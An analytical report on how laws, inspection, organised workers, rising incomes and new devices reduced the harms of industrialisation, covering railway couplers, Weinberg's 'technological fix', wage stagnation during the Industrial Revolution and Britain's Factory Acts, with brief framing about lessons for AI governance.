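# Political and Technical Remedies for the Harms of Industrial Technology, and What They Suggest for AI

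## What counts as a political or a technical remedy

Industrialisation is the shift from farming and hand work to powered machinery in factories, mines and railways. It made the countries that went through it far richer, but it also maimed workers, put young children into mills and polluted rivers and air. Over the following century and a half, people reduced most of those harms through new equipment, laws, public services, insurance and pressure from organised workers. It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed, because they usually arrived together.

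In the 1880s, American trainmen had to go between moving freight cars to join them, and many died doing it. According to Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, railways began to fit automatic couplers after 1888, and Congress made such equipment compulsory in 1893. Deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 per thousand trainmen around 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. It is hard to credit this fall to the coupler or the law alone. The railways had their own reason to buy the coupler, since it also raised productivity, but the law could not have worked without a coupler to require.

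The same question has come back with artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think societies can govern powerful technologies mainly by political and social means, as they eventually did with factories. Others put more weight on AI alignment, the technical work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend.

### Technical, political and social remedies

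A technical remedy, or "technological fix", is a device, material or process that reduces a harm without needing people or institutions to change much. For example, a metal guard over a gear wheel protects a worker's hands even if the worker is as tired or careless as before.

A political remedy is a law, inspection system, tax, public service or insurance scheme that a public authority sets up to reduce a harm or compensate for it. A social remedy is pressure or protection that people organise for themselves, through unions, strikes, boycotts or reform campaigns. A union's accident fund is a social remedy, but it becomes a political one if the state takes it over and makes everybody pay in.

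Many measures combine political and technical remedies. A city sewer consists of pipe, but somebody has to vote the money for it. This report uses "mandated adoption" to mean a law that obliges firms to use a technical remedy that already exists or can be built, such as the railway law of 1893. Arguments over credit are worst with mandated adoption, because admirers of engineering can point to the device and admirers of legislation to the statute. It helps to ask instead how much harm the device prevents where firms use it, and how many firms would have used it without compulsion.

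### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

The phrase "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates it to 1965 and describes how Weinberg spread it through speeches, letters to officials and an essay that seven periodicals printed within about a year.

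Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are harder than engineering ones because many more people have to make a decision, and they must be persuaded to behave differently, often against their immediate interest. Building the atomic bomb took far fewer decisions, and once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the scientists was fairly simple. Weinberg therefore asked how many social problems engineers could turn into technical ones. A technical fix, in his sense, either removes the problem without changing anyone's attitudes or alters the problem enough to make it easier to solve.

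Some of Weinberg's examples hold up well. An intra-uterine contraceptive device requires one decision, while the pill requires one every day. A safer car, an idea he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, cuts road deaths sooner than a campaign to teach everybody to drive carefully. More boldly, he expected nuclear reactors to desalt seawater so cheaply that dry regions could farm with it, and thought the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders had.

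The important example for industrial history is poverty. Marxists had proposed to end it by abolishing profit. Weinberg replied that mass production had made their argument out of date, since there was now enough to go round even if it was shared unfairly. In an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he conceded that this fix had taken a hundred years. That weakens the example considerably, because during those years workers in the industrial countries also formed unions, won the vote and pressed for factory laws and social insurance. Growth in output may well have been the main cause of the decline in poverty, but the essay offers no evidence on this and no way to separate its effect from that of the workers' political efforts.

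Weinberg raised many of the objections to technological fixes himself. He wrote that fixes tend to be incomplete and "metastable" (steady only until something disturbs them), and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His own example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. He agreed with critics that putting a fix into effect takes positive social action, and he concluded that technology would never replace social engineering but would buy time for it. In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), he described a "band-aid society" that lays one fix over another, and he held the interstate highways largely responsible for the decline of America's big cities. He insisted that social fixes go wrong too, and his main example was Marxism. Nuclear power was the technology he knew best, and he thought better reactors would need very long-lived institutions to look after them.

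Weinberg's weakest proposal responded to the Watts riots of August 1965, when police mistreatment of a Black motorist set off a week of unrest in Los Angeles. Johnston found that two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to a White House adviser suggesting air conditioners for slum housing, because riots seemed to come in hot weather. He later put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He meant the air conditioners to gain time for deeper changes, but if the cause was policing and poverty, cooler rooms would not address it. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer made this objection more generally in 1975, arguing that safer cars and polio vaccine make sense as fixes because they fit values people already hold, and that poverty is far less tractable.

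Nader wrote to Weinberg in October 1966 that such fixes had been around for years, citing the stair rail, the machine guard and the automatic railway coupler. The coupler is a weak example for anyone who hopes that fixes will bypass politics, because Congress had to act on it.

### Which problems suit a fix

Weinberg told a colleague that he wanted a general method for finding fixes. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed something close to one in a 2008 *Nature* article, "Three Rules for Technological Fixes". They compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Almost everybody wants both, and researchers have worked hard on both, with very different results. Pielke quotes the rules in full in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* also discusses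 the comparison.

Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and the solution. A vaccine meets this rule because the dose contains nearly everything that prevents the disease, so it works reliably even in a health system they call "notoriously dysfunctional". A method of teaching reading contains much less of what produces the result, which depends a good deal on the teacher and the students. Nelson's lecture slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, class education as a technology with a weak core, where good work takes skill and dedication, results vary from case to case, and tight routine often makes performance worse.

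They also require that people can judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The United States had almost 58,000 polio cases and more than 3,000 deaths in a single year of the early 1950s, and no cases in 2000. People can understand those figures without a theory, so doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers can work together without agreeing on much else. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that the teaching had become more effective over a century.

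The remaining rule is that research is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with folk wisdom and trial, well before anyone understood immunity, and it gave later researchers something definite to improve. Reading researchers have no comparable core to work on, so they keep returning to the question of how children learn.

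These rules of thumb come largely from two cases that the two men picked for contrast. Sarewitz (2021), in *The Vaccine Exception* in Issues in Science and Technology, went further, calling vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". Vaccines also depend on politics more than the contrast suggests. American states and school districts have policies to ensure that schoolchildren get them, and for Covid-19 the federal government paid for late-stage trials and factories and guaranteed a market. The rules are better read as a guide to when the politics will be easy.

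These criteria fairly quickly separate the factory harms that suit a technical remedy from those that do not. A machine guard meets them because it keeps the hand away from the gear, anyone can count severed fingers, and engineers can improve last year's guard. No device protects a worker from a fourteen-hour day in the same way. Pielke uses contraception to illustrate a further limit. People who want the behaviour itself to change will not see a fix that lets it continue as a solution. A safer mill, for example, does little to satisfy a reformer who thinks eight-year-olds should not work in mills.

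### The harms, and four rival explanations for their decline

Britain industrialised first, from about 1770, with cotton mills powered by water and then by steam, followed by coal, iron and railways. The United States and Germany industrialised later, growing fastest in the second half of the nineteenth century, and could copy existing remedies as well as machines.

The harms that drew most attention were child labour, very long hours, accidents, city water that spread disease, coal smoke, and long periods when output rose but many workers' real wages (what their pay could buy) hardly changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981) describes American factories after the Civil War, where inexperienced and often very young workers faced chemicals, dusts and "a confusing jumble of belts, pulleys, and gears". Around 1900, about 300 of every 100,000 American miners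 died at work each year, compared with about nine a century later. Aldrich finds only fragmentary evidence on American workplace safety before the 1880s and thinks it unclear whether machines made work more dangerous in general than animals, hand tools and ladders had.

A decline in a harm may be due to a law, organised workers, a new technology or rising incomes, and these causes can be hard to separate, as they are in American manufacturing between 1926 and 1939. Injuries fell from 24.2 to 14.9 per million hours worked, about 38 per cent. Laws had recently made accidents expensive for employers, and large firms had responded by setting up safety departments and guarding machines. Electrification had meanwhile improved the lighting and reduced the danger from the belts and shafts that carried power around the shop. Workers were also changing jobs less often, which meant fewer new workers,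 who are the most likely to be injured. Aldrich gives unions a larger role after the Second World War.

Rising incomes reduce harm more slowly and are easy to overlook. A family with more money can keep a child at school, and a worker with savings can turn down a dangerous job. As a country grows richer, people also move from mining to shop work, which lowers the national workplace death rate without making any mine safer.

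The four also lead to one another. Railway unions saw what the 1893 law had done and campaigned for more laws. Once accidents cost employers more, machinery makers designed safer machines. If a rescue needed both a device and a law, each can be given full credit for it, so shares of credit need not add up to a hundred per cent.

### How to tell whether a measure worked

Saying that a law reduced injuries means that there would have been more injuries without it. What would have happened without a measure is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it, usually from places that did not adopt the measure.

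Suppose two provinces, Northland and Southland, have similar factories, but only Northland passes a law requiring machine guards. The figures are injuries per thousand workers per year.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (law) | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Southland (no law) | 44 | 36 | −8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12 |

The law may not explain all of Northland's fall of 20, since injuries also fell by 8 in Southland, perhaps because of better lighting or more experienced workers. If Northland would have seen the same fall of 8 anyway, its rate would have reached 42 without the law. It reached 30, so the estimated effect of the law is 12 fewer injuries per thousand workers. This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the place that adopted the measure and subtracts the change over the same years in the place that did not.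 The two places need not start at the same level.

The comparison does assume parallel trends, meaning that without the law both injury rates would have changed by the same amount. Suppose that Northland's factories were also switching to electric power faster, and that this alone would have cut its injuries by 13. Then the law accounts for a reduction of only 7, and the estimate of 12 is too high. Researchers usually check whether the two rates moved in parallel in earlier years. The check is useful, but *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) points out that earlier parallel movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. Places also seldom pass laws at random. If Northland passed its law because its unions were growing, those unions were probably also bargaining over safety directly, and the method will attribute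 the effect of that bargaining to the law.

Sutton, Francetic and colleagues (2026), in *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies*, list further conditions, including no anticipation and no spillovers. A good law can look weak if either condition fails. If Northland's owners fit guards a year early because they expect the law, the "before" figure might be 46 instead of 50, and the estimate drops from 12 to 8. If Southland's owners buy the same guarded machines because manufacturers now build no others, Southland's rate might fall to 32, and the estimate again drops to 8.

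When states adopt a law at different times, the usual calculation can treat early adopters as the comparison for late ones. If the early law is still reducing injuries, the late law looks weak or even harmful by comparison. Sutton and colleagues recommend methods that choose the comparison places explicitly, and studies of such laws that predate those methods need to be rechecked.

The best-known use of difference-in-differences is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of a minimum-wage law, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania in February and November of that year, using Pennsylvania's change to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. They found no sign that the rise had cut employment.

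Comparing American and British railways cannot separate the effect of the coupler from that of the American law requiring it. The law did not apply to British trainmen, but their death rate from coupling also fell over the same years, from 0.94 to 0.74 per thousand. Subtracting that fall of 0.20 from the American fall of 0.95 leaves 0.75. This would measure the combined effect of the coupler and the law only if the two countries' rates would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, and one pair of countries with such different starting points is a shaky basis for assuming that. Separating the two effects requires estimating how many cars American railways would have fitted with couplers without the law. Because the law was federal, there were no American states outside it to use for comparison.

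## Why higher productivity did not at once raise wages

No technical device could make mill owners share the gains from their machines. The cotton industry is an example of how workers' pay could lag behind output for so long. It mechanised early, and Parliament repeatedly investigated its workers' complaints.

### Cheap yarn, then cheap cloth

Cotton cloth is made in two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces how machines changed each step. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to about 300 by 1795.

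Home spinners lost their work, and cotton workers rioted against the machines in 1779. But yarn was now cheap and plentiful, so more weavers were needed. Weaving was still a cottage trade that took little money or training to enter, and thousands of people took it up, many of them former spinners. By some accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while cotton factory workers' pay stayed at a little over 120 pence. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that the weavers' real wages more than halved over those years, and they get the same result with either of the two leading price indices. A parliamentary committee in 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal,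 potatoes and meat.

Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay had happened by 1820, when factories employed some 11,000 weavers, against 240,000 at handlooms. This timing does not fit very well with the usual explanation, the power loom, a weaving machine driven by water or steam. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that adoption was speeding up in these years, but their figures also suggest overcrowding, since the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as pay collapsed. The power loom probably completed the decline of a trade that too many people had already entered. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times the work of a cottage weaver, and by 1830 weekly handloom pay was down to 75 pence.

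Even so, about 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1831. Lancashire had few other jobs to offer, and the new factories preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Some men may also have kept weaving by hand because they would not give up their independence for factory discipline, which was the historian David Landes's explanation.

### Average output and the value of one more worker

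Employers can pay more when their workers produce more, but economists expect pay to follow what one more worker would add to output, since an employer has no reason to pay more than that. This amount, called the marginal product of labour, can fall while output per worker rises.

Suppose a workshop has ten weavers at handlooms, each making 10 yards of cloth a day. An eleventh weaver with a loom would add another 10. The owner then installs power looms. Four workers tend them and make 40 yards each a day. The other six carry yarn and sweep up, each adding about 5 yards a day by keeping the looms running.

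| | Handlooms | Power looms | Power looms and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily output of ten workers (yards) | 100 | 190 | 250 |
| Average per worker | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Added by an eleventh worker | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Output per worker has nearly doubled, but an eleventh worker would now add only 5 yards a day. If minding is easy to learn, the four loom minders are in a weak position too, because any of the six helpers would do the job for slightly more than a helper's pay. Everybody's wage then drifts towards the value of 5 yards. If cloth also gets cheaper, those 5 yards buy less.

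This can be reversed if cheaper cloth sells so well that the owner buys more looms and needs more minders, or if the new machinery creates new work. The last column shows the case in which the six helpers learn to repair looms and prepare patterns, and each adds the equivalent of 15 yards a day, as an eleventh worker would. When cotton spinning was mechanised, cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, who worked at the next stage of production. Mechanising weaving had no similar effect, because spinning was already mechanised and clothing was too small a part of family budgets for its falling price to stimulate much hiring elsewhere.

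### How Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, was at first optimistic about machinery. In 1817 John Barton, who had written on the condition of the labouring classes, told him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. But that December Sir William De Crespigny spoke there of machinery that had "so extensively superseded human labour", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

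In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He explained that he had previously assumed that whatever raised the income of owners would also raise the total output from which workers live, and he gave an example to show that it need not.

In an example of Ricardo's, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, so he recovers the wages and keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. He is as rich as before, since £7,000, £7,500 and £5,500 add up to £20,000, and his profit need not fall. But he can now employ fewer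 than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo's example depends on the capitalist paying for the machine all at once out of the wage fund. He admitted that he had assumed a sudden invention, and that in practice machines are introduced gradually and mostly paid for from new savings. He expected cheaper goods and higher profits to increase saving, which would in time re-employ people. Although he now accepted that machines could hurt workers, his policy advice hardly changed. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would go abroad and take all the jobs with it.

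Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably moved Ricardo, who sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, when weavers' protests were at their height. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since the chapter mentions neither weavers nor power looms. According to Cannan's *Ricardo in Parliament*, Ricardo's seat in the Commons had about twelve electors, which suggests how little influence the weavers had there.

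### The right technology and the power to bargain

Acemoglu and Johnson combine Ricardo's later view with that of E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, who stressed that factory workers lost control over their hours, pace and pay. They argue that workers share in the gains from new technology only if two conditions are met. The technology must raise the value of labour, by creating new tasks or causing enough hiring in related work, and workers must have enough power, at work and in politics, to claim a share.

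On their account, the early nineteenth-century cotton industry met neither condition. Weaving machines replaced people without creating much new work, few men could vote, and the law banned workers from bargaining together. From about 1850, railways and engineering created many new tasks, unions and the vote spread, and wages rose with output.

This fits the British story, but both conditions improved at about the same time, so we cannot tell from Britain alone how much each mattered. The weavers' history also casts some doubt on the second condition, bargaining power. Their best years came when merchants had plenty of yarn and needed people to weave it, though weavers then had neither the vote nor a legal right to bargain. The cotton factories are better evidence that bargaining power mattered. Employment in them rose from 126,000 in 1820 to 331,000 in 1850, yet real pay hardly changed.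 Weak bargaining power would explain that, but so would a growing population and the many ruined weavers looking for work, and we cannot separate these explanations using the wage figures.

### Luddites and threshing machines

Workers who could not legally form unions found other ways to bargain. In March 1811 a group of stocking knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, smashed 63 wide stocking frames, which made cheap, poor-quality goods. The movement spread to the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, and to weavers. Its members called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, a worker said to have broken two frames in 1779.

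The Luddites wanted employers to keep to agreed wages, maintain the quality of the goods and protect skilled jobs, and they did not object to machines in general. They often sent an employer their demands first and attacked only if he refused. They also tried to negotiate through the Company of Framework Knitters, the trade's official body. The government sent about 12,000 troops against them. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and courts hanged some of the accused and transported others. The movement had ended by about 1816 without winning any of the protections it asked for.

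It is hard to say how far machines caused Luddism, because war with France had also pushed up food prices. Economists have measured the part machines played in a later revolt, the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, when English farm labourers burned barns and broke threshing machines. These machines separated grain from chaff, work that had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. They found riots in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

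Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or bought them in places that were restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to isolate the machines' effect. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons that had little to do with their politics. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before. This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, provided wheat-growing areas did not differ in some other way that mattered only in 1830.

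The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives more than six extra riots per machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. Much of that gap probably arises because many machines are missing from the count, which relies on advertisements. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements mention a machine in only 36 of them. If the count misses eight machines in nine, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine.

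The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive because they could not use the soil method to test it. It fits the history of cotton, where spinners who could turn to weaving soon stopped fighting the machines. The government again sent soldiers, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

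### Did wages pause across the whole economy?

Handloom weavers were a small part of the workforce, so their ruin does not show that British workers in general failed to gain. The best-known argument for a general pause in wage growth is Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009). He estimated that output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers.

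Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital, which kept profits high. Industry needed a great deal of investment in new machines, houses and towns, and firms could not easily use extra workers instead. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment came from the owners' profits and rents. After several decades investment caught up with what the new technology needed, and wages began to rise with output. Allen built this explanation into a mathematical model of the British economy, which reproduced the date at which wages began to catch up, even though that date was not an input.

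The model contains no unions or voters, which counts against the idea that wages could not have risen without them. But it assumes that pay always equals the marginal product of labour, so it cannot show whether bargaining made a difference.

Other historians dispute the figures themselves. Allen's 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's 1998 wage series. Gregory Clark's series and that of Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, show much faster growth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, compared the wage series and used newer estimates of national income to recalculate the growth in output per worker at about 38 per cent.

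| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, with his own price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

By Feinstein's figures, workers received less than a third of the growth in output per worker, while by Clark's their wages rose faster than output. Most of the gap comes from prices, since their figures for money wages are very similar. Clark estimated bread prices from wheat prices because he suspected that loaves had got worse. Allen used recorded bread prices and pointed out that the law fixed the standard of the loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, whose evidence on this point is better. Humphries and Weisdorf objected that most series multiply a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked, so they used the pay of workers hired by the year. But if these workers' incomes rose partly because they worked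 more days, a family could be better off without earning more per day.

Crafts kept Allen's wage series and still found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent and real wages by 27.1 per cent. He also argued that the remaining gap does not show owners taking a larger share at the workers' expense. If a mill doubles its output per worker while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same, the mill takes in no more money than before, and its workers, on the same pay, can buy no more bread. The gain goes to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

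After allowing for this, Crafts found that labour's share of national income rose slightly between 1800 and 1840, from 55.8 to 59.2 per cent, whereas Allen had found a fall to 49 per cent. Profits took a growing share, but mostly at the expense of landlords. Allen had also found a fall when he checked his result using money values, from 50 to 45 per cent between 1801 and 1841, but that check relied on older estimates of national income, which Crafts thinks greatly overstated growth in output per worker.

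This dispute has become part of the argument about AI. In 2025 the columnist James Pethokoukis warned in the Washington Post that AI might bring another Engels' pause, and that politicians would slow the technology rather than wait for the pause to end. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, replied that December in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It argued that historians contest the pause, that labour's share of income barely changed, and that output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830, which left little new wealth for anyone to capture. It also blamed war debts and bad harvests.

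ITIF's point about slow growth is a good one, which it took from Crafts, as its earlier note, ITIF (2020), makes clear. But slow growth explains why workers gained so little rather than showing that they gained much. On Crafts's own figures, real wages rose by only 11.6 per cent from 1770 to 1820. Bad harvests and war debts are also reasons for a pause in wage growth, so they are not evidence against one. ITIF also quotes, without naming it, an article reporting large material gains after 1820. The claim resembles one that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson made in 1983, before Feinstein's lower figures were widely accepted. ITIF also complains that the term "Engels' pause" comes from Engels, but Allen coined it, and Engels's politics have no bearing on whether real wages stagnated.

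Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue in *The Past and Future of Work* that debates about automation rely on simplistic histories of the Industrial Revolution that make people too optimistic. New jobs have outnumbered lost ones over two centuries, but many of the people who lost the old jobs became unemployed or found their skills worth less. National averages hide these losses. Crafts rejects the idea of a great transfer from workers to owners, but he still calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating". His main example is the handloom weavers.

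None of these wage series shows what would have happened without the machines, but Crafts offers a rough estimate. Britain's population grew by about 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. If the old relationship between population and wages had held, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. If that is right, even the small rise in wages was a considerable achievement, and new technology deserves some of the credit. The estimate does not show that workers could have got no more, or whether stronger unions or a wider vote would have brought the later gains sooner.

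## Legal limits on child labour and working hours

Parliament left the handloom weavers' pay to the market, but it did begin to limit who could work in the mills and for how long. It started with pauper apprentices, children whom parish officials sent to the mills, often far from home, to work for food and lodging but no wages. Many were orphans. Cotton mills had about 20,000 apprentices in 1800, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Over the next century, the Factory Acts extended the limits to other children, then to women, and in practice to men. Historians still disagree about how much of the decline in child labour in the mills was due to these laws and how much to better machines and higher family incomes.

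### Laws without inspectors

The *1802 factory act* applied to any mill with at least three apprentices or twenty other workers. It required owners to wash the rooms with quicklime and water twice a year, and it limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, with none at night. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint visitors to check on the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee learned in 1819 that many counties had appointed visitors at first, but appointments tailed off, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners stopped registering their mills. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who kept registering.

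By then steam engines had let owners build mills in towns and hire the children of local families, whom the 1802 Act barely covered. An Act of 1819 banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited those aged nine to sixteen to twelve hours a day. But a magistrate could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law, and the mill's workers had good reason not to do so. In 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that there had been two prosecutions in six years. His own Act of that year made enforcement somewhat easier. But it accepted a parent's word for a child's age, although parents who needed the wages often had a reason to lie, and it freed the employer from blame if they did.

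### Inspectors, certificates and registers

Parliament changed the method of enforcement in 1833 with an Act that covered wool as well as cotton. According to UK Parliament, the Act barred children under nine from working in mills, limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week and required them to have two hours' schooling a day, and limited those aged 13 to 17 to twelve hours a day. Four salaried inspectors could enter any mill at work, make regulations and act as magistrates. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi, 1997) cites an 1835 survey of 982 mills in England and Scotland, so there were very few inspectors, about one for every 245 mills surveyed. Their assistants had no right to enter a mill until 1844.

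England had no national register of births until 1837, so the inspectors also needed a way to tell how old a child was. Under the Act, a surgeon judged each child's age by looking. On later certificates, quoted in *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025), the surgeon confirmed that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of one aged at least eight. The surgeon did not have to see a baptism record, so a big seven-year-old could pass.

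The 1844 Act lowered the minimum age to eight but cut young children's hours. A child aged eight to twelve could work six and a half hours a day and had to spend three hours at school. Alternatively, the child could work ten hours on three alternate days and attend school for at least five hours on the days between. People called these children half-timers. Mills ran for much longer than six and a half hours a day, so owners who wanted children at the machines all day had to organise them in relays, with one set working in the morning and another in the afternoon.

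The Act also required mills to keep the surgeon's certificates in a book, and to keep school registers for at least six months. The registers recorded each half-timer's school hours on each weekday and the reason for any absence. An inspector could now check one record against another. If he found a girl minding a machine at an hour when the register recorded her in class, someone had to explain the discrepancy.

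Relays also removed much of the reason for preferring young children. At Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire in 1851, every half-timer earned 1s 3d (one shilling and three pence) a week and a full-time beginner earned 2s 6d. Two half-timers sharing one place therefore cost as much in wages as one thirteen-year-old beginner, and the mill also had to see to their schooling.

The schooling was the weakest part of the system. Inspectors reported that some large mill towns, including Oldham, had few or no decent schools. In 1843 the government proposed new factory schools under Church of England control. Protestants outside the Church saw this as an attack on them, and opponents sent Parliament petitions with more than two million signatures. Ministers dropped the plan, and the 1844 Act did not address the supply of schools.

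### The Ten Hours Act and how owners got round it

Mill workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire formed Short Time Committees to campaign for a ten-hour day. They asked for limits on children's hours, but many hoped this would shorten the men's day too, because a spinning room could hardly run without the children who tied broken threads. Their best-known publicist, Richard Oastler, wrote in 1830 that Bradford's mill children were worse off than slaves on sugar plantations. In 1832 a Commons committee under the MP Michael Sadler collected shocking but partisan testimony from mill workers. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) cites an account of how the witnesses were selected and coached, and notes that Engels, himself a critic of mill owners, rejected the report as too biased.

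In 1844 the House of Commons rejected a twelve-hour day for women and young people by 186 votes to 183, and then rejected a ten-hour day by 188 to 181. The government withdrew its bill and passed another that kept the twelve-hour limit. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women, and young people aged 13 to 18, to 63 hours of work a week from July 1847 and 58 from May 1848.

The ruin that opponents of shorter hours had predicted did not happen. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior had argued that a cotton mill working eleven and a half hours a day earned its whole net profit in the last hour, so a ten-hour day would eliminate it. His arithmetic treated the year's spending on raw cotton as fixed, although a mill that runs for less time also uses less cotton.

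Many owners got round the Act by using relays. The law let a mill employ young people at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, and it limited each worker's hours without requiring everyone to start and stop together. An owner could therefore spread a woman's ten hours over fifteen, sending her out for an hour or two at a time while other workers took her place. The men kept working, and an inspector who came in at seven in the evening could not tell whether the people he saw had worked ten hours or thirteen. In 1850 a court ruled that relays were legal.

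Parliament responded that year with a compromise. Women and young people could work only from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. or from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. This ten-and-a-half-hour working day was slightly longer than the one campaigners had won in 1847, but it was much easier to enforce because anyone in the street could see whether a mill was still running after hours. An Act of 1853 applied similar hours to children, whom some owners had been using in relays to keep men working into the evening. In 1878 an Act brought almost all manufacturing under the law, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*.

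### Did the Acts take children out of the mills?

Nardinelli thought the laws did little beyond speeding up a change already under way. He argued that mills were already using fewer children before 1833 because steam was replacing water power, the self-acting mule (a spinning machine that automated more of the spinner's work) was spreading, and family incomes were rising. Carolyn Tuttle, an economic historian, is fairly convinced that the laws were a weak deterrent. Fines were small and enforcement was loose, so breaking the law cost little compared with what a child's work was worth.

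Galbi's figures support an early decline. Between 1816–19 and 1835, the share of cotton workers under 18 fell from 47 to 39 per cent in surveys of Manchester, from 58 to 36 per cent in Stockport and from 65 to 47 per cent in Preston. He argues that the first mills relied on children because few adults were used to factory discipline, and that those children then grew up into a supply of trained adults. In an 1833 survey of cotton mill managers, 84 per cent of those with an opinion preferred workers who had started "from infancy". Galbi also found that two years' experience raised wages by 18 per cent for boys and 26 per cent for girls of the same age. But his figures cover everyone under 18, so they are weak evidence about children under 13, whom the 1833 Act mainly affected.

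According to the inspectors' returns, the number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent. Nardinelli points out that the inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after the 1835 count, so the drop came just as enforcement began.

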